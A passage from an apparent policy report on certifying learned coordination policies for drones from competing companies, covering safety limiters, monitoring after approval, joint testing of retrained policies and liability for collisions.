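Some favor keeping the policy outside the safety-critical path and giving the final decision to a simple limiter that engineers can verify with standard methods. ARP4754B can then allow a lower assurance level for the policy, provided the limiter is independent of it and contains its failures.

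This approach reduces capacity because a limiter has to allow for the worst that the neighbours might do, so it keeps larger gaps than a good policy needs. It can also leave agents stuck, so the developer needs separate evidence that agents make progress and are treated fairly.

The strongest objection is that the policy often stays in the safety-critical path even when the diagram places it outside. If company A takes no credit for the policy or the limiter, the collision rate in the example is 6 × 10⁻⁷, six times the target. To meet the target, the limiter alone must resolve at least 85% of the conflicts that reach it. The failures of pairwise barriers and of Zongo and Wei's action filter suggest this is difficult in dense traffic. An applicant who says the policy doesn't matter for safety should have to show results with a deliberately bad policy behind the limiter.

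The opposing camp wants to assure the policy itself, with evidence about how the developer trained it, where it works and how it responds to unusual inputs. EASA (2026) takes this approach for machine learning in general, arguing that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. The approach suits a coordination policy because the policy determines how traffic builds up and how often the limiter has to act.

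Researchers have started to build such arguments. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is an assurance case for the explainability of an agent from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the British air traffic company NATS. The agent learned in a simulated copy of London's area control centre. Explainability is only one part of an argument that the agent is safe.

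Assuring the policy is expensive mainly because each retraining produces a different network, so the developer has to repeat the simulations, the proofs and the tests with other companies' policies. The main objection is that this evidence covers only the neighbours in the tests. An unchanged network can become unsafe when a neighbour's network changes. A limiter has the same weakness if it assumes that neighbours brake in a certain way, but an engineer can write that assumption in one line and monitor it, whereas a policy may depend on habits of its neighbours that nobody has identified.

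For now, a drone developer should rely on a limiter for separation, partly because aviation's machine-learning standard doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. The policy still needs testing. If the limiter overrides one command in three, the policy is pushing traffic towards danger, and the safety case depends on the limiter working perfectly in situations that its designers expected to be rare.

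### After approval

The assumptions need monitoring from the first day of operation. The traffic service can count how many drones fly at each height and how many share plans. Each company can report its software version, which shows whether the third assumption still holds. A limit also needs an automatic response, such as holding a twelfth drone on the ground if it would enter the region at the same height.

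Company A expects one pass within 25 metres in about 140,000 flight hours, which is too rare to test the claims about the layers. It should therefore count an earlier event, such as collision avoidance having to act. If the safety case is right, this will happen about three times in 100,000 flight hours. The chance of eight or more is then only about 1%, so eight is a reasonable number at which to reduce traffic and investigate.

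For roads, the European Commission has tested which measurements work as early warnings, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports scores of 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for the time to collision. The first score means that if an analyst picks one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the measurement ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. These results don't show that a rise in near misses between two robotaxi fleets predicts a crash between them.

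After a near miss between two companies' vehicles, each company holds only part of the evidence. Company A's log may show that a drone ahead braked suddenly, while only company B's log shows why. Companies won't readily give such records to a competitor. The Commission has proposed confidentiality rules for sharing monitoring data, and wants objective criteria for what a company must report. A neutral body should match the two logs, and companies should also have to report events in which their vehicle was nearby but didn't hit anything.

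### When one company retrains its policy

Suppose company B installs a new policy that saves time by braking later. Company A's policy was trained on B's old behaviour, and now fails in two conflicts out of ten instead of one. Although A has changed nothing, its collision rate rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is above the target.

Ordinary change control would miss this, because it covers only changes to a company's own product. A shared procedure could work as follows:

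1. Company B gives the test laboratory a sealed copy of the new policy.
2. The laboratory runs it in simulation with the current policy of every other company, and with B's own previous version.
3. It measures the failure rate, delay and longest wait for every company, including those that changed nothing.
4. If any company's safety case no longer holds, B changes the policy or accepts a limit on where it flies.
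5. B installs the update on a few drones, and the other companies watch their own indicators during the trial.
6. Every company adds the new version to the list in its safety case. B keeps the old version ready in case it has to go back.

The simulations need not take long. In the example, company A's safety case fails if its policy fails in more than about 15% of the conflicts that reach it. About 360 simulated conflicts are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15% nine times out of ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If five companies each update four times a year, and each update is tested against the other four companies, there are 80 pairings a year, or about 29,000 simulated conflicts. Groups of three or more companies need further tests. Most of the effort goes into building a simulator that all the companies trust.

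One company's retraining can also prompt another's. If company A retrains its policy in response to B's update, B's test results are out of date. Fixed release dates would prevent this. All companies could submit new versions once a quarter, and the laboratory would test them together before any of them fly. An urgent safety fix can't wait three months, so a company should be free at any time to ground its drones or spread out their departures. Going back to an earlier version would still require testing it with the versions that other companies now fly.

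Another solution is to agree on limits to behaviour, such as how hard a drone may brake and which of two merging drones yields. A company could then retrain its policy within the limits and test it only against them, so each product would need one test instead of one for every pairing. The limits would reduce performance somewhat, and someone would have to show that drones that keep to them are safe together. The simulations over Frisco, where learned policies did best alongside fixed rules, offer some support.

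### Who answers for a joint failure

Each company is currently responsible for its own product, but no one is responsible in advance for how different companies' products interact. EASA says authorities should ask applicants who remains responsible under advanced automation. At the UN, the European Commission has proposed dividing responsibilities between the companies that design automated vehicles and those that operate them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United Kingdom has pointed out that legal responsibility could become unclear if a supplier gets approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. Both points concern companies involved in the same vehicle, so they don't settle who is responsible when rival companies' vehicles collide.

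After an accident, courts have to divide the blame. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, an injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider how other products expected to be used together with it could foreseeably affect it. It is unclear whether two competing drones in the same airspace count as "used together". If each drone's control policy was reasonable by itself, a court might find neither drone defective, and the injured person would need another basis for a claim, such as the operators' negligence or their insurance.

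A regulator can avoid some of this uncertainty by assigning responsibility before flights begin. A workable division is:

| What happened | Who should answer |
| --- | --- |
| A drone broke the agreed limits on behaviour | Its operator, which can recover costs from the developer |
| A company installed a policy without the joint tests | That company |
| The traffic service passed on a wrong or late flight plan | The traffic service supplier |
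| Every drone kept to the limits and two still collided | The body that set the limits must correct them; the operators' insurers share the compensation |

The last row needs the most attention, because the companies could otherwise spend years arguing that each had followed the rules. The aviation or road regulator, or an organisation it supervises, should set the limits, so that it has the power to stop all the fleets while engineers look for the cause. Companies should pay for a collision even if they did nothing wrong, though they may object, because they chose to fly in shared airspace and profit from it, while anyone hit by the wreckage had no say in either company's policy.

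None of this works unless investigators can replay an encounter. Each operator should have to keep the exact version of its policy, along with that policy's inputs and commands, and lock these records against changes or deletion as soon as a near miss or collision occurs. If a company has deleted the version it was using, investigators cannot replay its side of the encounter.
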